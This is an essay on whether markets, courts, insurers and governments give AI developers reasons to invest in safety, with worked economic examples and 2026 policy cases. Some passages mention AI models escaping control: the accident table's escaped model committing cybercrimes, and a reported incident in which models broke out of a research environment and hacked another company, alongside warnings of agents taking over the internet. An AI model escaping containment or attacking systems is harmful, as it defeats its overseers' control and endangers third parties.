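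Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which offers a rough test of whether businesses were paying mainly for caution. If they were, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the practical quality of Anthropic's models, saying that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

Businesses also tend to want a narrow kind of safety. They want a model that does what they ask, keeps their information confidential and does not embarrass them. They gain much less from a model refusing to help a stranger build a biological weapon, and some customers, like the Pentagon, want fewer limits.

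Anthropic told investors that caution could cost it money. It warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*), and said that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list was unusually thorough, at 69,800 words to Meta's 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The warnings therefore show only that Anthropic's lawyers thought caution might lose money overall.

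Daniela Amodei made a similar concession at Stanford, saying that a new tension had emerged over the pace of deployment as models became more capable. Anthropic had recently delayed its most capable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that her brother Dario had already said in February that it was difficult to balance safety against commercial pressure.

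Economists who study product safety would expect this mixture. In the research that Trout reviews, a good reputation can partly make up for buyers not being able to see how safe a product is, but less so as competition increases. When buyers can judge safety and the products are close substitutes, companies may even spend too much on safety to win each other's customers.

### A provider and its competing clients

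*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market would produce when one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, which use it to serve their own customers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

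The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

where N is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The size of b sets how much accidents cost, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. The provider's data helps every firm, but a firm's own data suits its business better, so Tsoy counts n examples from the provider as n^ρ of the firm's own, with ρ between 0 and 1.

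The following figures are invented to fit these equations. Six agencies offer similar services, and each example of safety data costs $10. Accidents reduce an agency's profit by $400,000 if it has 10,000 examples and by $200,000 if it has 20,000. The extra 10,000 examples cost $100,000 and save $200,000, so every agency adds them. Beyond 20,000 examples, more data costs more than it saves.

Most of that gain comes at the other agencies' expense. An agency with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals, who lose $150,000 between them. The six agencies together therefore gain only $50,000 from spending $100,000. When all six do this, each ends up $50,000 worse off than if they had all stopped at 10,000 examples, the amount that would maximise their combined profit.

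In general, a firm's gain from lower costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With six firms and a γ of 0.75, as in the example, the factor is 4. It is above 1 whenever at least two firms compete, so competition always leads client firms to value safety more than the industry as a whole would. The rivalry that makes developers hurry in the racing models makes these firms careful, because accidents raise their own costs. Adding more firms does not keep increasing their care, though. Each firm then earns less, and it collects less safety data.

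The provider may spend too little on safety because it must pay for it before it bargains over fees. Suppose another dollar of safety training would save six agencies 30 cents each, or $1.80 in all. If the provider can recover only half of this through higher fees, it would get back 90 cents, so it would not spend the dollar. The agencies would gladly pay for the training together, but each bargains separately.

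The chatbots may be no less safe as a result, because while the agencies are still collecting their own data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The main loss is then that six firms pay for work that one could have done more cheaply. If the provider does all the safety work, it may spend too little or too much by the industry's standard, because the clients' rivalry also raises what they will pay for a safer model.

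Tsoy analyzes only "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risks. The result depends on that restriction, because accidents in the model are frequent enough that more data makes them steadily rarer, and the firms that can prevent them lose money when they happen. Pandemics started with an AI model's help would not be frequent enough for that, and they would not cost money to the firms that could prevent them. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety spending much, but providers in the model choose only how much to spend on safety, so they cannot race to build a more capable AI model.

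### Reputation after an accident

A scandal can make a developer act when pressure from its customers does not. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. xAI restricted the feature in January amid a public outcry and an investigation by California's attorney general.

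Grok's users were getting the pictures they had asked for, and most of the people shown in them were not users, so ordinary demand gave xAI no reason to stop. Similar cases had surfaced as early as May 2025. Publicity and the threat of legal action did give xAI a reason, but only because the harm was so visible.

Anthropic lists damage to Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, according to Nolan. But a developer does not bear all the harm from a scandal. Trout compares a possible AI disaster with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, because such a disaster would hurt the reputation of every company in the industry. A developer that counts only its own losses will do too little to prevent one, even if nobody outside the industry suffers.

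### Lawsuits

Several families have sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, alleging that the chatbots contributed to mental health crises and suicides among young people. The company announced new safety features after the lawsuits began and has agreed to settle. OpenAI faces similar claims. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT helped him explore methods of suicide. OpenAI responded that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

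These cases suit the courts unusually well because each has an identifiable victim, a single company and a written record of the conversation. If an attacker had used three models and a textbook, it would be much harder to prove what part any one model played. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, points out that even ordinary users struggle to prove cause and fault. Many turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, and providers often limit their liability by contract.

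The effect of a new rule on safety also depends on whether it adds liability or only moves it. Tsoy finds that if a regulator shifts part of the existing liability from client firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety does not change. Additional liability increases spending on safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost makes the business less profitable, and spending on safety may fall.

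### Harm larger than the company

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a company owns. The economist Steven Shavell described the resulting judgment-proof problem, in which those who could not pay for all the harm they might do ignore any harm beyond the value of their assets.

A developer worth $1 trillion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the danger would save society five times what it cost, but the company would spend $10 billion more than it expected to save. Another precaution might reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion without changing its probability. That would avoid $80 billion of expected harm but save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

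Trout asked whether developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, about the most that any company can insure against. In 2025 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived such a claim if investors had given them more money. Anthropic has since grown, and its $131 billion in hand would cover the claim six times over. Its success has given it more to lose from an accident of this size, as people who trust the profit motive would predict.

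The calculation considers only a company's finances. Trout came to doubt that the judgment-proof problem is the main one, and thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies each had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. Executives also have non-financial reasons to avoid a catastrophe, starting with their own survival, but these reasons will not slow them down much if they think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

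### Insurance

A developer that had to insure itself against disasters would pay a premium every year, before any disaster happened, and if the insurer charged less for better precautions, the developer would have a reason to take them. Studies of environmental damage that Trout cites found that companies with too few assets to pay for the damage took less care, and that compulsory insurance can help. But an insured company may take less care because someone else will pay, so insurance improves safety only if the insurer checks what the company does.

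There is not enough insurance available to cover the largest harms. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.2% of the $10 trillion loss in the example, and American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Existing policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Insurers are now withdrawing from some of the smaller AI risks too. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published six forms for excluding generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a year later there were 4,078 state records of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Under the broadest form, a builder who used AI for a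 single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. When insurers removed cyberattacks from general policies, businesses could buy that cover separately, but no state-licensed insurer yet offers separate cover for AI.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked theirs. Other policies do not mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims and that insurers have no common standard. In 2025 Trout thought that existing policies would cover most AI accidents seen up to then, but warned that this could change quickly if many insurers adopted exclusions.

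Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, not the developers. A business that can no longer pass its losses to an insurer has more reason to ask which model is safest, and that should help careful developers. But an insurer that excludes AI no longer needs to find out which models cause claims, so buyers lose information that they could hardly gather themselves.

### Proposals to change who pays

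Trout would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but would leave insurance for routine accidents to the market. The developers would all buy from one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and no developer could simply set up its own. The insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund, as American car insurers do by jointly funding a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout's employer did not fund the work, but it sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution.

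The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested using lawsuits over smaller accidents to deter ones too large for courts to deal with. If a model did modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay punitive damages for the risk it had taken. The company in the trillion-dollar example would then be charged for the risk while it could still pay. Courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that.

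*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing liability instead. Developers that joined a system of private oversight would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users of their models. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of the models and under laws such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. A weaker version would presume the developer was not at fault unless the victim proved otherwise. The proposal addresses a real problem, because heavy liability for an uncertain technology can make companies too cautious to offer useful products. But it would remove the financial penalty for misuse, which is among the gravest dangers, and rely on private oversight in its place.

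In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. Better information would help buyers who care about safety, but it would not make a developer pay for harm to third parties.

### Which harms cost a developer money

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or other people, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. The examples below are Trout's.

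| Accident | Who suffers | How often | What the developer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user follows a model's bad advice | Customers | Often | Sales, and damages if the user can prove the cause |
| A model reproduces copyrighted work | Other people | Often | Damages, because the owner can identify the copy |
| A coding model's error shuts down a major platform | Customers | Rarely | Sales and damages, up to what it owns |
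| A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes | Other people | Rarely | Damages if anyone traces the crimes to it, up to what it owns |

The profit motive works best when customers notice the harm, know whose product caused it and can go elsewhere, and when accidents happen often enough for the developer to learn from them. It works worst when the victims were never customers and the developer may go for years without an accident while saving money on precautions every month. A young company that must show growth to its investors this year will find those savings especially attractive.

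Research on catastrophic risks is also at a disadvantage because rivals can use the results without paying for them. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased decisions as one example of a safety problem, and Trout infers from this that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But researchers' opinions are a weak measure of what companies spend, and people in most fields would like more research in their own field.

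Those who trust the profit motive can reply that the two kinds of safety overlap. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, and a developer that trains its models to do so also gains some control over a model that might otherwise act against the developer's wishes. Many experts doubt that refining such training methods will be enough for much more capable systems. Even if it were enough, it would help only against models that disobey, because a model that follows instructions well is also more useful to someone planning an attack.

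## The case that governments share the interest in fast growth

Where customers and courts do not make AI developers careful, a government still could, by imposing the same rule on all developers or charging them for the danger they create for third parties. People who doubt that governments will do this point out that governments also gain from AI. They collect taxes on the industry's profits and wages, they may come to own part of it, and they want its products for their armed forces before a rival state has them. A rule that slowed developers down would then work against the government's interests as well as the companies'.

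### Tax revenue in California

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters, raises more from personal income tax than from any other source. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, and the state taxes those shares as ordinary income once the employee fully owns them. An employee with 1,000 shares has $100,000 of taxable income if the price at that point is $100, and $200,000 if it is $200. The state therefore collects more when share prices rise, even if the companies hire nobody.

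California's income tax collections grew at twice the historical norm over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives state lawmakers non-partisan advice. The office attributes this growth to investment gains and stock pay among people with high incomes. Chas Alamo, an analyst there, used the accounts of a dozen large technology companies to estimate the tax collected on stock pay. He told the news site CalMatters that it made up about 10% of all the income tax that employers withheld in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier.

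Alamo's dozen companies included Nvidia and Google, but also PayPal and Intel, which depend much less on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were left out because their shares did not yet trade publicly. His figure therefore measures how much California relies on technology shares in general. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has probably increased that reliance.

A government can avoid depending on a windfall by saving it, but California has largely spent its windfall from AI. In May 2026 the governor's office raised its revenue estimates by about $16 billion, almost entirely because of enthusiasm about AI. Its budget still relied on about $20 billion that the state had withdrawn from its reserves or not paid into them, as the Legislative Analyst's Office found in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's final budget depended largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay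 major cuts to healthcare, according to Yu's *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026).

Even if the boom fades gradually, the office expects a deficit of $2 billion at the end of the 2027-28 fiscal year, and Yu reports that it could reach $15 billion a year later. To close a gap of that size, lawmakers would have to reverse nearly every expansion of state services since 2019-20 or introduce a new tax bigger than California's current tax on top earners.

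The office also estimated that if the stock market crashed over the course of 2027, annual deficits would exceed $30 billion, about an eighth of the $247 billion that the governor proposed to spend from the state's main account in 2026-27. The nearly $20 billion he planned to have left in reserve would cover about eight months of such a deficit. The office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble, and KQED's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026) linked the office's warning to a slide in Nvidia's shares.

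A safety rule could reduce this revenue even if tax rates stayed the same. If investors expected the rule to delay new models, they would pay less for the companies' shares, and the same number of shares paid to employees would bring in less tax. If employers withheld $100 billion a year in tax, $10 billion of it from stock pay, and a rule lowered the companies' share prices by 20%, the state would lose $2 billion, as much as its forecast deficit for 2027-28. But a 20% fall would be an extraordinary reaction to a testing requirement. If shares fell by 1%, the state would lose $100 million, which it could make up from other sources.

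The industry already cites this connection. Kaitlyn Harger, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank that technology companies fund, told CalMatters that "California's social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry." CalMatters reported the remark alongside the argument that the state should avoid overregulating AI. The budget figures support her remark, but they are not evidence that safety rules would harm the industry. CalMatters also notes that California has done more than any other state to try to regulate AI, which suggests that fiscal dependence alone does not determine whether a state tries to regulate.

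The boom has done less for California's workers than for the state's treasury. The Bay Area lost technology jobs between September 2024 and August 2025, and the extra income tax comes from a relatively small number of employees. So officials who must balance the budget have a stronger interest in high share prices than most voters do.

### Public ownership

A government that owned shares in an AI developer would gain directly from the developer's growth. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). Trump presented the idea as a benefit to ordinary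 Americans, and Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) quotes him in its title.

OpenAI had reportedly been discussing something similar with the White House for more than a year. OpenAI proposed that companies donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass some of the returns from AI on to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's own donation at 1% to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. Anthropic did not take part, and Stan pointed out that there was no legal mechanism for the plan.

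OpenAI and the US government were still only discussing the stake in early July, when Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) raised the conflict of interest that would follow if the government regulated a company it partly owned. A 5% stake was worth $42.5 billion at OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, and $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation at which investors reportedly bought shares in November. If the government had accepted the stake as a gift in June, it would have gained $20 billion in five months and had that much more to lose from a delay.

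The conflict grows with the size of the government's stake. If a delay cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with the 50% stake that Sanders wanted.

These sums look smaller beside the tax the government already collects. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the government gets 21 cents of each dollar of a developer's taxable profit. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remaining 79 cents, or about 4 cents more, raising its share to about 25%. Anyone who thinks 25% would corrupt the government's judgment should already worry about 21%. The stake would be much more visible than the tax, though. Few people notice when a safety rule slightly lowers next year's tax receipts, but an official who delayed a release could see the price of the government's shares fall the same day.

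The United States has had a regulator with this kind of conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

### A share of chip sales to China

The US government has also begun to charge for permission to sell AI chips to China. It restricts these exports because the chips could help Chinese companies and the state develop advanced AI and military applications. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped licensing such sales. In August it let the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume selling some weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to certain Chinese customers for 25% of the revenue.

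Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 how he and Trump had negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026). Huang said Nvidia would have found it very difficult to make a profit at 50%. He called the 25% a licensing fee for inspecting the technology and said Nvidia had never before paid the government a percentage of its revenue.

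Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had objected to the first deal, saying "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." His complaint is a clear example of the charge that governments sell safety for money, although he was worried about a stronger China rather than an uncontrollable model.

So far the US government has made very little from chip sales to China relative to its spending. The Commerce Department has licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200 chips to Chinese companies, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). If Nvidia sold them all at an assumed $30,000 each, it would take in $17.4 billion and the government would receive about $4.4 billion. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so that would cover less than six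 hours of spending.

Nvidia has sold very few H200 chips to China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In August Nvidia said these sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and it wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 chips. It also told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

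A sum this small probably did not decide the policy. Huang said that Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the country, and Huang himself argued that they helped American industry. The fee may have mattered mostly as a way to defend the decision. The administration was willing to trade some of its strategic advantage for business, but it kept the most valuable part. It still refuses to let Nvidia sell its best chips to China, and since mid-November it has tightened its controls, including those on data centres in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

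China's behaviour is even harder to explain by a wish for speed alone. Its officials first blocked imports of the H200 and then let in only small quantities, although Chinese technology companies still rely partly on foreign chips. Beijing is accepting slower progress in AI for now, presumably because it wants those companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers so that the country depends less on the United States later.

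### Rivalry between states

A government can bind every developer on its own territory but not those abroad, so the cost of a rule depends heavily on where the competing developers are. In the earlier example of two companies, each lost $200 million in profit if it waited a month alone, but only $30 million if both waited. An American rule makes both wait if both are American, but if one is Chinese, the American company waits alone, and most of its lost profit goes abroad along with the tax on it. Much like the companies, each government then loses more if it alone requires the wait than if both do.

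Governments face more pressure than companies to develop AI quickly, because they fear losing more than revenue. If officials believe that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, they may see even a month's delay as a risk to their nation's independence, and almost any danger from an untested model will look small by comparison. Governments are also likely to find it harder than companies to trust an agreement to slow down. Two developers might both admit the same outside evaluators, but neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's inspectors into its military laboratories.

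The fear of falling behind a rival may be exaggerated, as *Against racing to AGI* argued, and a catastrophe that crossed borders would also hurt the country that won the race. Each government therefore has reason to want a limit that binds its rivals as well as itself. A government that says its rivals make restraint impossible ought to be looking for such a limit, and if it isn't, rivalry is probably not its only reason for refusing to slow down.

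### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces worry about who else has AI, but they also buy it themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a government pressing a developer to remove limits on the use of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

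Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. A senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad had made the department doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

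On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept all lawful uses, which it refused to do on the 26th. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance on that scale violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The first is a safety argument in the ordinary sense, since an unreliable weapon might kill the wrong people, while the second would apply even to a model that worked perfectly.

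The government could have just ended the contract, but Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By September the department said it no longer used them.

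The contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so losing it would hardly have mattered. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract. A developer that refuses a military demand may therefore have to consider what it earns from every customer that also works for the Pentagon. Anthropic could absorb the loss because its other sales were growing fast. A smaller company might have given in.

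Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws exclusively to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court in San Francisco ruled first, on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

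On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one indefinitely.

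The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects the company's right to campaign for AI safety, but found that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

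Katsas's reading of the law could cover almost any frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests and regularly replace one version with another. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a company openly enforcing limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

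On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Appeals in both cases could last for years.

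The Pentagon also had a safety argument. Katsas took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, which could be deadly for the soldiers involved. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which failure was worse and who should decide. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to test its models less or release them sooner, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether governments want AI developed quickly. It is much better evidence that a powerful customer can make it extremely expensive for a developer to limit how its models are used.

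### What governments lose when AI does harm

A developer can ignore harm to strangers, but many of those strangers are citizens of a state that has to treat the injured, repair the power grid and answer to voters. This is the main reason to expect governments to be more careful than companies. In the earlier example, a month of testing costs the company $200 million in profit and avoids $500 million of expected harm. A government that received 25 cents of every dollar of profit, through tax and a 5% stake, would lose $50 million because of the test. If it cared about all the harm, it would still insist on the test.

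A government might not care about all the harm from AI, because some of it would fall on other countries. An American government that counted only harm to Americans would reach different conclusions depending on how the harm was spread across countries.

| Harm that the government counts | Benefit of the month's testing | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $500 million | $50 million |
| A quarter, roughly America's share of world output | $125 million | $50 million |
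| 4%, roughly America's share of world population | $20 million | $50 million |

If the damage from an accident would be spread in proportion to wealth, the government should still require the test. The benefit would only just exceed the cost if the government also counted the further $70 million that customers would lose from the delay. If the damage would be spread in proportion to population, as it might be in a pandemic, the government would do better financially by skipping the test. Governments thus have externalities too. They have good reason to prevent an attack on their own power grid, but less reason to prevent a disaster that would mostly happen elsewhere.

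Officials may also discount harm because they expect it after they have left office, or because they do not believe the warnings. Tax revenue arrives every year, and the department that spends it will notice if it stops, whereas an accident that a rule prevented does not show up in the budget.

Depending on the industry for tax revenue can give a state a reason for caution, because a serious accident might frighten investors and cause the crash that California fears. Suppose again that a rule lowers share prices by 20%, which costs the state $2 billion, and that a crash would leave it $30 billion short in a single year. The rule would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a crash by about seven percentage points. If it lowered share prices by only 1%, at a cost of $100 million, a cut of a third of a percentage point would be enough. The Legislative Analyst's Office is worried about a speculative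 bubble, not an AI accident, so these figures show only that a government with a financial stake in the industry need not oppose every limit on it.

California could also reduce its dependence. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended putting an extra $20 billion into reserves, and in November the office said that building a budget without allowing for a downturn would be unduly risky. If lawmakers had followed such advice from the start of the boom, they would have less reason to protect share prices now.

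A public stake might also help, since shares usually carry votes. A government with 5% of a developer could ask awkward questions at its annual meeting, but other shareholders could easily outvote it. With half, it could probably stop a release. Its share of the $200 million in lost profit in the example would then be $100 million, still well below the $500 million of harm avoided. But a government can use its votes for any purpose. The administration that proposed taking a stake in Anthropic in June had spent the spring punishing the company for limiting military use, and it might well have used its votes to remove those limits.

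Officials within the same government also have different interests. One office in California warns against relying on AI revenue, while the governor relies on it. Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk, and a federal judge overturned part of what he did. The officials who would set safety rules are often not the ones who collect taxes or buy weapons. The interest in growth is most likely to prevail when one official is responsible for safety rules as well as taxes or weapons, as a president or governor usually is.

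### Tax concessions for data centres

Governments probably do not support AI mainly for the revenue, given how much of it they give away. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax to attract the centres. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's audit commission. The commission found that the state recovers only about half of the forgone revenue through other taxes.

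Such concessions suggest that governments care more about growth and power than about revenue. If so, a safety rule that cost the treasury a little money would meet less resistance than one that sent construction to another state or let a foreign rival catch up. A government that pays to attract companies will also hesitate to do anything that might make them leave.

A state that wants revenue can still offer a tax break. Virginia competes with other states for data centres, and it collects nothing from one built in Ohio. Giving up part of the tax may be the only way to get the rest, just as an AI developer racing its competitors may give up a month of testing to keep its customers. Governors may also care more about announcing a large investment than about the revenue it eventually brings in.

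Local governments often gain the revenue that the state gives up, because they collect property tax on data centres and the equipment inside. In one Virginia county, data centres provide nearly a third of all local revenue. That county depends on AI at least as heavily as California does, but it receives the money whether or not developers carefully tested the models that run there.

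## The case that safety warnings themselves serve the companies

Governments learn about the dangers of AI largely from the companies that sell it. A model that could help plan an attack could probably also draft a contract, so a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it capable. Some critics conclude that developers warn of disaster because the warnings help them raise money and influence the rules they will have to follow. If these critics are right, the warnings don't show that developers take safety seriously.

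### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) reports that his social media comments drew more than 110 million views. Another Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, wrote that most staff agreed with Coxon, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%.

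Days later, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared global standards, with the United States in the lead.

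Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that, in warning about AI safety, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

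Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves." Coxon had written in his resignation post that the fears of people in the industry were "not a marketing stunt".

### What a company gains by warning

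Warnings can work as advertising even when they are sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real, but points out that companies with record valuations need a record-breaking technology to sell. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. The critic Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

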